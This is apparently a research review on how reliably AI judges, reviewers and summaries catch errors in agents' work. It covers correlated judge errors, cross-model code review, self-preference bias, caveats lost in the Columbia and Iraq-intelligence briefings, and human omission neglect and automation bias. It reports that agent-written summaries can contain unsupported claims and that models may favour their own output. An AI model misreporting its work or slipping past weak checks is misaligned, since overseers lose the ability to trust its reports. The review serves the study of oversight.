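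Choosing a model from a different company made little difference. Among six leading models, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between a leading model and a small, openly available one was only 0.07, but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time. A vote by all six leading models and five small ones was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote by Sol, Opus and Grok alone.

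The figure of 0.56 may be too high, because if some of the reference answers are wrong, accurate judges will all appear to make errors on the same items. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the reference answers at random and found that the correlation hardly changed, but they report this for ten weaker judges, which were wrong more than a third of the time. A few bad reference answers would matter much more for judges that are wrong only 8% of the time.

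Other results suggest that using a mix of models is a weak safeguard. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 was right. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a different kind of model that returns a probability instead of text.

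### Reviews of code and documents

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared second opinions from the same model in the same conversation, the same model in a new conversation, and a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten talk scripts, all in Korean. Each contained five planted errors, and a program matched the reviewers' findings to them.

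Starting a new conversation hardly helped. Claude's F1 was 27.1% in the conversation where it had written the piece and 28.6% in a new one, a difference that was not statistically significant. A second review in the original conversation was worse, at 21.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than Claude overall, but the result depended on the material:

| Reviewer, given only the finished piece | All | Code | Tutorials | Talk scripts |
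|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, new conversation | 28.6% | 40.7% | 24.5% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 29.8% | 40.7% | 25.8% |

Song measured the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of planted errors both found by the number at least one found. The average overlap was 52% for two new conversations with Claude, 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4, and 37% for Claude and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a different model found somewhat different errors.

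One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, compared with 64 for two reviews by Claude. The mixed pair missed 65 errors, and would have missed about 54 if the two models' misses had been independent. The correlation between their misses is about 0.3, lower than the figures for judges above, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

The mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, rather than because it is a different model. On the 29 pieces where Song could compare them, the mixed pair found 82 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, not a significant difference. The matching program may also have undercounted the errors Claude found, because Claude wrote many of its reviews in English and the program compared them with Korean descriptions of the errors.

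Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested only code. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, each wrote programs for 116 competition problems. A reviewer then read each program, without running it, and returned a final version. These are the shares that passed hidden tests:

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
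| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Self-review raised GPT-5.5's pass rate by 12.9 points and left Claude's unchanged. GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 failures and broke six working programs, while Claude fixed three of its own and broke three. Most of GPT-5.5's failures were therefore mistakes it could correct on a second look. Claude took more than twice as long as GPT-5.5 to write each program, and Xiang and colleagues suggest it may already have done much of the checking while writing.

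GPT-5.5 did the most damage when it reviewed Claude's programs, fixing 3 and breaking 13. In one case, it replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed. The set-up made this more likely because the reviewer had to return a complete program and could not just list possible problems.

Neither Song nor Xiang and colleagues tested how well a model reviews a summary against its source. Their results apply most directly to an agent's code and documentation, and are only indirect evidence of how well a model would check its own report of its work.

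### Whether models favour their own text

The best-known evidence of self-preference concerns summaries. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and choose between their own summaries and those by people or the other models. All three tended to choose their own. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text, the models' preference for it grew in step with their ability to recognise it.

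A model may choose its own poor summary because it can't tell which of two summaries is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated the experiments with a control for this. They took cases where GPT-5 rated the judge's own summary the worse of the two, and replaced it with another model's summary that was also worse. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave the replacements 18 to 23 percentage points more support than their own summaries. Their support for their own worse summaries had been 47% to 50% without the control, about what guessing would give.

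Across all the tasks that Roytburg and colleagues repeated, the control removed 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Some remained, especially in larger models. On a general knowledge test, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points.

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether models resist corrections to their own drafts. Each draft broke a simple instruction, such as to write everything in capitals, and a program confirmed that a proposed edit would fix the problem without causing another. The models that had written the drafts rejected 15.3% of these edits, while other models seeing the drafts for the first time rejected 20.4%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment provided no evidence that models defend their own work.

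It covers only 85 drafts by older, mid-sized models and doesn't include code review or summaries. The comparison is also rough because the other models differed greatly in how strict they were. Judging which of two summaries is better leaves more room for bias than deciding whether a sentence is in capitals. But Roytburg and colleagues found little self-preference even for summaries, so the 2024 result looks overstated.

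Judges may still favour text from related models. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models gave chat answers from their own family 3 to 8 percentage points more support than other judges gave the same answers. Answer order was a bigger problem in the same experiment: the judges changed their choice 55% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of two answers.

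AI judges may also favour machine-written text, which using a judge from a different company wouldn't fix. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), which covers over 94,000 judgements of summaries, reports that models increasingly preferred other models' summaries to human ones as the two became less alike. This is a mistake only if the human summaries are better. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but a Qwen model gave them a rating of 310 on the Elo scale used in chess, compared with 2,490 for reviews by GPT-5.2. A gap that large implies that the Qwen model would choose GPT-5.2's review in practically every comparison.

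The problem is not universal. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, five models from 2026 gave summaries separate scores for qualities such as faithfulness and fluency, and human summaries beat each model's summaries 70% to 95% of the time. These results exclude each model's votes on its own summaries. Including those votes reversed some rankings between people and models, so they are worth excluding even if self-preference is usually weak.

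### A model reading its own family's work

An agent's work report is a model's summary of its own work. To test directly whether this affects the summary, models from two companies could each summarise their own traces and the other's, but nobody seems to have published such a test. In the Hugging Face investigation, GPT-5.6 Sol analysed transcripts from related models, but no other company's model analysed the same transcripts, so that analysis doesn't settle the question.

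The closest experiment is by Oin (2026), in *LogDx-CI*. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini summarised the logs of 35 failed software builds, and other models then used the summaries to work out what had gone wrong. The scores run from 0 to 1:

| Model that read the summary | Summary by Claude Haiku 4.5 | Summary by GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.583 | 0.654 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
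| GPT-5 mini | 0.608 | 0.652 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, able to search the full log | 0.690 | 0.749 |

Same-family and mixed pairs each do better in two of the four rows. Oin counts three for mixed pairs, but one of those is GPT-5 mini reading its own summaries. Same-family pairs average 0.657 and mixed pairs 0.674, a difference well within the variation Oin expects from so few cases. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that a summary works better or worse for a reader from the same family as its writer. It covers logs from ordinary software, so it can't show whether a model describes its own family's behaviour too favourably.

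### When a second check is worth the cost

An outside standard, such as a test or a written specification, is usually the best check to add first. Zietsman (2026) planted bugs in short programs and compared AI reviewers with executable specifications, which are examples of required behaviour that a computer can run. Claude found every ordinary bug, such as a miscounted page, even though a Claude model had written the code. The reviewers did worse when the bug broke a specialist rule. Four reviewing tools, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, each tried five times to find a violation of a medical coding rule, and all 20 attempts failed. Another program had swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft, and Claude described the swapped values as correct in all five attempts.

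The specifications caught every bug, but this was nearly certain because Zietsman wrote them knowing where the bugs were. The failures are more informative because a reviewer can't notice a broken rule that it doesn't know, and adding reviewers doesn't help if none of them knows it. A team's rule might be in an internal policy that no model has seen in training.

The outside standard for a summary is its source, which mattered more than the price of the judge in the tests by Kumar and colleagues. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) applies the same idea to the summaries agents write for themselves when their records grow too long. In one widely used system, 83% of failed runs traced back to an action that carried out a specific entry in the summary, and most of those entries had no support in any tool output. Min and Chen had Jev check each entry for a source in the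 tool outputs or the previous summary, and deleted entries without one. This improved reliability by 2.1% to 8.9% and took one inexpensive request per summary. Like FaithDetector, this check cannot restore what a summary leaves out.

Using a new conversation for any review is worthwhile because it costs almost nothing extra, but Song's results suggest it helps only a little. Repeating a review in the same conversation seems to waste money.

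Having a different model review the work costs more, and that model has to be good enough to justify the price. Xiang and colleagues calculate that, at the prices at the time, having GPT-5.5 review its own programs cost about $0.95 for each additional working program, while having Claude review them cost $1.40. Having Claude write the programs with no review cost $0.23 per problem, about half as much as having GPT-5.5 write them and Claude review them, and slightly more of the programs worked. So it can be better to spend the money on a stronger writer. If the reviewer is weaker than the writer, it is safer to have it list possible problems than to let it rewrite the work.

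Paying for a different model to check the work makes most sense when a missed error would have serious consequences and no test or specification covers it. Song's results suggest a different model is more likely to help with documents than with code. A team can measure the benefit before paying for a second model on every report. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the errors that judges share. For example, if people have already found the false claims in 100 reports, the team can run both models on those reports and count how many of the first model's misses the second one catches.

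## Briefings that buried the caveats: the Columbia shuttle and Iraq's weapons

A second check is useful only if the person making the decision hears about it. In January 2003, engineers noted that the foam that had hit the space shuttle Columbia was hundreds of times larger than any piece in their tests. In 2001, nuclear experts in the US government disputed a claim about Iraq's weapons, more than a year before Congress voted on going to war. Both times the experts put their doubts in writing, but the officials making the decisions mostly relied on summaries by other people. Official inquiries later traced the doubts from one document to the next, so we can see who left them out and whether a careful reader could still have found them.

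### The foam strike on Columbia

Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003. Less than a minute and a half later, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and knocked a hole in the left wing. As the shuttle returned to Earth on February 1, hot gas entered the hole and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts.

During the flight, engineers on the Debris Assessment Team tried to work out how bad the damage was. They asked for pictures of the wing, but NASA managers refused. In its *Report Volume I*, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) criticises the refusal because it left the engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it.

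Instead, they relied on Crater, a computer model that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Boeing, a contractor, ran the model. Boeing's experienced team in California had recently handed the job to engineers in Houston, who were working without the California team's guidance for the first time, and nobody asked that team for help.

The Debris Assessment Team then briefed the Mission Evaluation Room, a group that gave engineering support during the flight, using Boeing's slides. One slide contained the following points, from top to bottom:

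| Position | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration" |
| Top | Boeing had reviewed the test data behind Crater |
| Below that | Crater had predicted much more damage to the tile coating than the tests produced |
| Middle | Foam needs a lot of energy to break the coating, but a big or fast enough piece can do it, and can then badly damage the tile |
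| Second to last | This flight was far outside the range of the tests |
| Last | The foam had a volume of 1,920 cubic inches, and the test pieces had a volume of 3 |

"Conservatism" here means that the model tended to predict too much damage. That was reassuring only for pieces like those tested, which were slightly bigger than a golf ball. Engineers estimated that the real piece was 640 times as large (1,920 ÷ 3), about the size of a small suitcase. Later analysis reduced the ratio to about 400, still far too large for the tests to show whether the shuttle was safe.

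The board printed Edward Tufte's analysis of the slide. Tufte, an expert on the presentation of information, points out that the title is about the choice of test models, not the damage, although a hurried reader could easily take it as good news about the tiles. He proposes instead "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models." He also counts five uses of "significant" or "significantly", with meanings ranging from an effect barely detectable in a test to damage that would kill everyone aboard.

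The slide has a salience error because it puts the most important fact last. Anyone who read to the end could have found it, and the slides also circulated as email attachments.

Tufte (2003), in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, a discussion on his website, quotes the board's account of how the next summary lost the caveat. The manager of the Mission Evaluation Room thought Boeing's analysis was rigorous, although the engineers had described it as incomplete and uncertain. He condensed their presentation into an informal spoken report for the Mission Management Team, the senior managers in charge of the flight, and left out the uncertainties. The managers spent three minutes discussing the engineers' 40-minute briefing.

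Discouraged by the refusal, the engineers had also left out a slide about the need for better pictures. Other engineers at two NASA centres had described their worries about the foam in emails, but these never reached the Mission Management Team either.

The spoken report left out the size difference, so the senior managers would have had to ask for it. Psychological experiments on missing information suggest that people seldom notice when a briefing lacks something. The board proposes a demand that any manager could have made: "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed." An honest answer would probably have included the 640-fold difference.

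### Whether the slides were to blame

The board writes that a senior manager could easily have read the slide without realising that lives were at stake. It also criticises NASA's "endemic use" of slides in place of technical papers. During the investigation, NASA officials repeatedly gave the board slides when it expected reports.

Tufte goes further and argues that PowerPoint is "inherently defective". He says he compared several thousand slides with other ways of presenting information, and that if the program were not at fault, nearly all its users would have to be stupid. Readers of his website disagreed, including Karl Keller, a communications consultant, who replied that the slide's vague wording and faulty logic would have been just as bad in a Word document.

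Another reader, the advertising writer David Glover, rewrote the slide in three short points: the tests used small pieces of foam, the piece that hit Columbia was much larger, and nobody knew how much damage it could cause. His version is much clearer and shows that a slide can convey the caveat. But Glover wrote that the real piece was only 10 to 20 times larger than the test pieces. It was at least 400 times larger, so readers would have noticed his caveat but greatly underestimated the problem.

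A third reader asked for experiments comparing PowerPoint with other methods. Tufte didn't cite any, and called the board's experience "a fairly clean test". That was one organisation with no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the fault lay with the software. Short bullet points plausibly encourage people to drop qualifications, but the Columbia case is weak evidence that PowerPoint is inherently defective.

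The managers' existing beliefs probably mattered more than the software. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat the strikes as harmless. When a piece came off in the same way in October 2002, officials preparing for the next flight repeated their earlier reassurances, and they did not discuss the incident when they reviewed Columbia's readiness to fly. After the strike on Columbia, the chair of the Mission Management Team looked up NASA's reasoning for continuing to fly and called it "lousy" in an email. Recordings of the team's meetings still show her hurrying towards the conclusion that there was no "safety-of-flight" issue, so a better title might not have changed her mind.

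These beliefs also help explain what happened to the slide. In the passage Tufte quotes, the board writes that the slide's layout highlighted what management already believed. Someone who expects good news has little reason to move a worrying last line to the top of the next summary.

Even a perfect summary of Boeing's analysis would have been of limited use, because the slide was about tiles and the foam hit the carbon panels on the front edge of the wing. The most useful thing the engineers could have told the managers was that they could not answer the question with their model and needed pictures.

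### The dispute over the aluminium tubes

In 2001, US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of high-strength aluminium. Iraq could have used such tubes as the bodies of small rockets or adapted them for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the form of uranium used in bombs.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2004) reconstructs the dispute in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq*. On April 10, 2001, the CIA wrote that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". The next day, the Department of Energy, which employed the government's nuclear experts, judged another use more likely. Within a month, its analysts found that Iraq had previously bought similar tubes to make rockets.

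The measurements supported the Energy Department's view. This table compares the tubes Iraq wanted with its old rocket tubes and with a centrifuge that Gernot Zippe designed in the 1950s. The CIA had claimed that the new tubes matched Zippe's design.

| Measurement (mm) | Tubes Iraq wanted | Iraq's rocket tubes, declared in 1996 | Zippe's designs, according to the CIA | Zippe's closest real design |
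|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 900 | 900 | 279–381 | 332 |
| Outside diameter | 81 | 81 | 74–82 | 76 |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 1 |

The new tubes had the same measurements and aluminium alloy as the rocket tubes. Their walls were more than three times as thick as those in Zippe's design, but the CIA's wrong figure made them look only 18% thicker. Energy Department analysts corrected the figure several times over the following year, and Zippe confirmed that they were right. *Technical Difficulties*, an article from the Brookings Institution, traces the error from a Defense Intelligence Agency paper of August 2001 to the government's main assessment of Iraq's weapons in October 2002. The chart in that assessment had no column for the rocket tubes. The government acknowledged in a footnote that Zippe's report did not state the wall thickness.

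The CIA pointed out that Iraq had tried to hide that it was the buyer and had asked for unusually precise manufacturing. But Iraq was not allowed to import any military goods, so it would have hidden a purchase of rocket parts too. Engineers who designed American rockets told the committee's staff that the precision was unnecessary but that an inexperienced engineer might well ask for it.

In September 2002 the CIA also asked outside contractors for a second opinion on the tubes. They finished in a day, using only material the CIA had given them, and did not discuss it with the Energy Department. They concluded that the tubes suited centrifuges.

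### How the dissent appeared in each document

That month, senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by all the intelligence agencies. These often take months, but the agencies produced this one in weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. The estimate was ready on October 1, with a summary at the front called the Key Judgments. Three days later the government published a shorter public version, the white paper. The dispute over the tubes looked different in each one.

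| Document | Readers | The dispute over the tubes |
|---|---|---|
| Full estimate | Officials and members of Congress | Long dissents by the Energy and State Departments, with their reasons |
| Key Judgments | The same people | "Most agencies" see "compelling evidence" of a nuclear programme, and the Energy Department's disagreement about the tubes follows in brackets |
| White paper | The public | "Most intelligence specialists" think the tubes are for centrifuges and "some" do not |
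| CIA review of Iraq's weapons declaration, December 2002 | The president | The tubes are suitable for centrifuges, with no mention of disagreement |

The phrase "most agencies" was accurate but misleading. The Senate committee explains that the majority included two agencies that collect intelligence but do not analyse it from all sources. The four agencies that do were split two to two on the tubes, and the nuclear experts were among the dissenters. The Silberman-Robb commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to find out what had gone wrong, later warned that such wording can hide that the dissenting agency knows more about the subject.

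The white paper made this worse by leaving out the names of the dissenting departments. Officials at the National Intelligence Council, which wrote both documents, told the committee that they never reveal disagreements between agencies in public papers. If Iraq learned that some American experts believed the tubes were for rockets, it could use that as a cover story. This is a sensible reason for secrecy, but the public had no way to know that "some" included the government's own nuclear experts.

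Another change affected the whole white paper. The official in charge did not know which agency would appear as its author, so he told his staff to avoid the word "we". They deleted phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess", which made judgments read as facts. In the classified estimate, for example, the agencies judged that Iraq had biological agents, but the white paper presented this as fact. The official told the committee that his reason was purely stylistic, and that he thought readers would understand that everything under the heading "key judgments" was a judgment.

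Some deletions changed more than the style. In the estimate, the agencies admitted that they had "little specific information" about Iraq's stock of chemical weapons, then guessed its size at 100 to 500 metric tons. The white paper kept a version of the guess, "a few hundred metric tons", and dropped the admission. The committee concluded that removing the caveats misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public.

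The CIA's omission in December is harder to excuse, because by then the disagreement was well known. The CIA reviewed Iraq's weapons declaration to the United Nations and gave the review a title beginning "U.S. Analysis", as if it represented the whole government. The review went to the president before the State and Energy Departments had seen a draft. A State Department analyst complained by email, but the CIA's talking points on the same subject a week later also left out the dissents. An Energy Department analyst replied that relying on such claims would make the administration "ultimately look foolish", and gave the tubes as an example.

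### The president's daily briefs

The president had probably been reading about the tubes for well over a year. The CIA told the Senate committee that its first assessment of them appeared in the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles the president receives each morning. The committee could not check this because the CIA did not hand over the article and the White House refused to provide the briefs.

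From July 2001 to July 2002, the CIA wrote at least nine more assessments mentioning the tubes. Most went only to senior officials, so analysts at other agencies could not read them and object. George Tenet, the CIA director, told the committee that he did not learn of the dispute until mid-September 2002. The committee concluded that until then he could have given the president only the CIA's view.

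The Silberman-Robb commission (2005) had access to some of the daily briefs, so it could say more in *Case Study*, its report's chapter on Iraq. It found that the articles were so short that they had little room to express doubt, and their attention-grabbing headlines had none. Frequent articles on one subject also gave the impression that evidence was accumulating, even when they all came from the same source. Elsewhere in the report, the commission noted that some headlines were more alarming than the articles below them.

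Readers of the briefs could not have corrected this impression by reading more carefully, because ten articles repeating one report look much like ten articles based on ten reports unless the writer identifies the source.

### Who read the full estimate

Unlike the public, members of Congress could all read the classified estimate before the vote on October 11, 2002. It was 92 pages long and would have taken about two and a half hours to read, assuming 400 words a page and 240 words a minute.

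Few members of Congress read the full estimate. The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report* (the NIE is the estimate) describes a survey of senators who took part in the vote. Twenty-two said they had read the full document, the offices of 38 others said the senators had not or could not remember, and 36 declined to comment or did not respond. The true number may be lower, because senators would have been embarrassed to admit not reading it. In 2004 the Washington Post had reported, citing congressional aides, that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond the summary. The Senate committee later said it had no record of who had read the document.

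Several senators defended their reliance on summaries. John Kerry, who voted for the war, said he had read the summary and heard the rest directly from senior officials. Ben Nelson, who also voted for it, said that "everybody gets summaries" and that he had read the parts he thought most important.

It is unclear whether reading the whole estimate would have changed their votes. Bob Graham, then chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, voted against the war and cited the dissents by the State and Energy Departments, according to PolitiFact's *When a briefing isn't as good as a book*. Patrick Leahy also read the estimate and found enough reason in it to vote no. But Pat Roberts read it and concluded that Iraq had the weapons, and Russ Feingold voted against the war after seeing a draft and attending briefings. Senators who were already doubtful may also have been more likely to read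 the estimate, so its readers' votes are weak evidence of its effect.

The survey also explains less about the tubes than it seems to, because the Energy Department's dissent was in the Key Judgments. A senator who read only those pages could have learned that the nuclear experts disagreed, and the full text added their reasons. The Key Judgments therefore included the dissent but gave it too little prominence, while the white paper and the CIA's December review omitted information their readers needed.

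### The analysis behind the summaries

Even a reader who went through all 92 pages would have found strong support for the wrong answer. The estimate cited the Army's experts on ground weapons, who judged the tubes very unlikely to be for rockets. To a senator, this would have looked like an independent expert check on the CIA's conclusion. But when the Senate committee interviewed the analyst responsible, it learned that he had not known about the Medusa, an Italian rocket with a body of the same alloy and size. He had not read the Energy Department's papers or spoken to its analysts either.

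Both inquiries placed much of the blame on the analysis itself. The Senate committee concluded that the evidence did not support the claim that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The commission found that analysts had asked whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge and paid too little attention to how much better they suited rockets. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the analysts treated this as a cover story. By then, almost no evidence could have counted against their theory. Neither inquiry found that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions.

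Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no sign that it had tried to rebuild its capacity to make nuclear weapons after 1991. They concluded that rocket production was the best explanation for the tubes.

Presenting the Energy Department's dissent more prominently would have helped, but it would not have corrected the main error. The department was right about the tubes but still believed, because of other evidence, that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. Only the State Department disagreed, so even a perfectly balanced summary would have reported that three of the four main analytical agencies held this mistaken view.

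Some doubts never appeared in any summary the decision-maker could check. Most of the agencies' information about mobile laboratories for biological weapons came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. According to the commission, serious doubts about him emerged within the agencies between the October estimate and February 2003, when Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations. Powell was trying to remove questionable claims from his speech, but nobody told him about the doubts.

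## Whether readers notice what a summary leaves out

The managers who heard about the foam strike on Columbia could have asked how big the foam was, but people ask about a missing fact only if they notice it is missing. Since the 1970s, psychologists have been testing how often people notice. Most of the experiments concern cars, bicycles and other everyday products. The few with AI-written text mostly involve doctors.

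### Why a car won't start

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They gave college students a fault tree, a diagram that sorted the possible causes of a car failing to start into branches. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch accounted for. The instructions warned that the listed causes probably did not cover everything, so the tree ended with a branch for "All Other Problems".

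Some students saw a tree diagram with all six main causes, while others saw one with three of them removed. Removing a cause from the diagram doesn't make it less common, so students who saw the shorter tree should have added the missing causes' share to "other".

| Cause | Full tree | Short tree A | Short tree B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
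| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| What "all other problems" should have been | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The share that students gave to "other" causes should have risen by 39 percentage points with tree A and 53 with tree B, but it rose by only about six and 15. Students gave most of the share belonging to the missing causes to the ones they could see. In a follow-up, people shown a short tree also judged that cars fail to start less often. If the same holds for work reports, a report that lists few problems could make the whole project look safer.

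Slovic and colleagues repeated the test with car mechanics who had about 15 years' experience on average. They describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which seems a little harsh. With tree A, the mechanics put 21.5% in "other" when the right figure, based on other mechanics' answers to the full tree, was 44.1%. They made about 41% of the necessary adjustment, compared with 16% for the students. The groups of mechanics were small (13 and 16 people), but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not adjust fully.

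The students' mistake was reasonable, because someone who draws a diagram of causes normally includes the important ones, so a reader may assume that anything missing is minor. People reading an agent's work report probably make the same assumption, and it is wrong whenever the agent has left out something important.

### Judging by the facts on the page

Consumer researchers have studied omission neglect since the early 1990s. In one early experiment, people who knew little about cameras rated a camera as highly and as confidently after reading a few good points about it as after reading many. Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003), in *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, tried to find out why.

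In one study, 171 students read four comments about a bicycle. Some read about its cornering, comfort, frame and styling, and others about its gears and brakes, warranty, weight and ride. The students then listed the features that matter most in judging any bicycle. On average they named 2.25 of the four features they had read about and 1.23 of the four that the other group had read about. The description had influenced the standard they used to judge the bicycle. In the invented experiment with leaked test questions, someone who reads only that accuracy rose from 71% to 75% would be thinking about accuracy, and might never wonder where the test questions came from.

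Sanbonmatsu and colleagues found three things that weakened the effect:

- **Expertise.** Students who knew a lot about bicycles named 2.22 features they had read about and 1.78 they had not, a difference that was not statistically significant. There were only 18 of these students, so the effect may have shrunk without disappearing.
- **Comparison.** On a scale from −4 to +4, students rated a car with three good features at 1.29 when they saw it alone. They rated it at 0.66 when they saw it next to a car with six other good features.
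- **A full list of criteria.** After reading about a car's three good features, some students decided how much weight those features deserved, compared with "all other attributes", and then rated the car. They gave the three features 81% of the weight and rated the car at 1.65. Others did the same with a list of nine features. They gave the same three features 35% of the weight and rated the car at 0.31.

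The full list made the ratings much more cautious, but it did not significantly reduce the students' confidence in them.

In *The illusion of information adequacy* (2024), Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher ran a larger test with 1,261 American adults. Each read an article about a school whose water was running out and recommended whether it should merge with another school. The control group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. Each of the other groups read the neutral point and only one side's three arguments.

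People who had read only one side's arguments rated their information as adequate, and themselves as competent to decide, just as highly as people who had read everything. They were also more confident in their recommendation (71 on a 100-point scale, compared with 65). About 88% of those who had read only the arguments for merging recommended it, compared with 55% of those who had read everything and about 23% of those who had read only the arguments against.

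Some of the one-sided readers then received a second article with the missing arguments. Gehlbach and colleagues expected them to stick to their first opinion, and about two thirds did. But enough changed their minds that these groups recommended the merger about as often as the control group. The school was fictional and nobody had a prior opinion about it, so a developer who has already merged a change may be harder to persuade.

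Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge the objection that their readers could not have known that anything was missing. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, avoided this problem by telling participants how the computer chose what to show them, and he paid them for accuracy. The computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed every remaining number on the same side of 100 as the guess, adding numbers from the other side only if there were fewer than three to show.

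In one round, participants who guessed "above" saw 130, 130, 150 and 70, which average 120. Both hidden numbers had to be below 100, and such numbers average 70. The best estimate was therefore:

(130 + 130 + 150 + 70 + 70 + 70) ÷ 6 ≈ 103

A substantial share of the participants ignored the hidden numbers and averaged the ones they could see. They did so more often when Enke made the visible numbers harder to average, even though the hidden numbers were no harder to work out and people spent longer on the task. A developer working through a dense technical report may have the same problem, because understanding what the report says leaves little attention for what it omits.

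People can also notice a gap and draw the wrong conclusion from it. In theory, a seller with good news would tell buyers about it, so buyers should treat silence as bad news. *Missing Product Information Doesn't Bother Consumers as Much as It Should* describes experiments in which people were much too forgiving of sellers who deliberately withheld information.

### Trusting an automated aid

In the experiments so far, people judged a description. Research on automation bias studies people who could check the facts themselves but also had a machine's help. They make two kinds of error. They follow wrong advice, which is the risk when a summary makes a false claim, and they miss what the machine doesn't flag, which is the risk when a summary leaves something out.

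In the main experiment of *Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka's team, 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half the students had a computer that announced events and told them what to do. The computer failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. The team had told the students that the computer could make mistakes and that the gauges were always right.

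| | With the computer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the six the computer did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The last row is easy to overlook because the experiment is best known for the other two. The students did better overall with the computer because it helped them with the many ordinary events. Whether such an aid is worth having depends on the seriousness of the events it misses. An agent's report that is right about 94 routine matters but omits six others could be very useful or very harmful, depending on how serious those six are.

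The students underestimated the computer, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, and they relied on it anyway. This is a reason to doubt that telling readers how accurate an AI system is on average would protect them. In Skitka's table of correlations, students who thought the computer made more mistakes made fewer errors themselves, although the accompanying text gives the opposite result, apparently by mistake. Even so, doubting the computer may not be what reduced their errors, since students who catch more of its mistakes will naturally think it makes more.

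Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning system falsely told professional pilots that an engine was on fire. The pilots had just been reminded of five other signs of an engine fire, but virtually all of them shut the engine down on the warning alone. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a warning was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers also found that pilots sometimes "remembered" confirming signs that had never appeared. Developers who describe in interviews how they check an agent's work may be similarly mistaken.

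Doctors make similar errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
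|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

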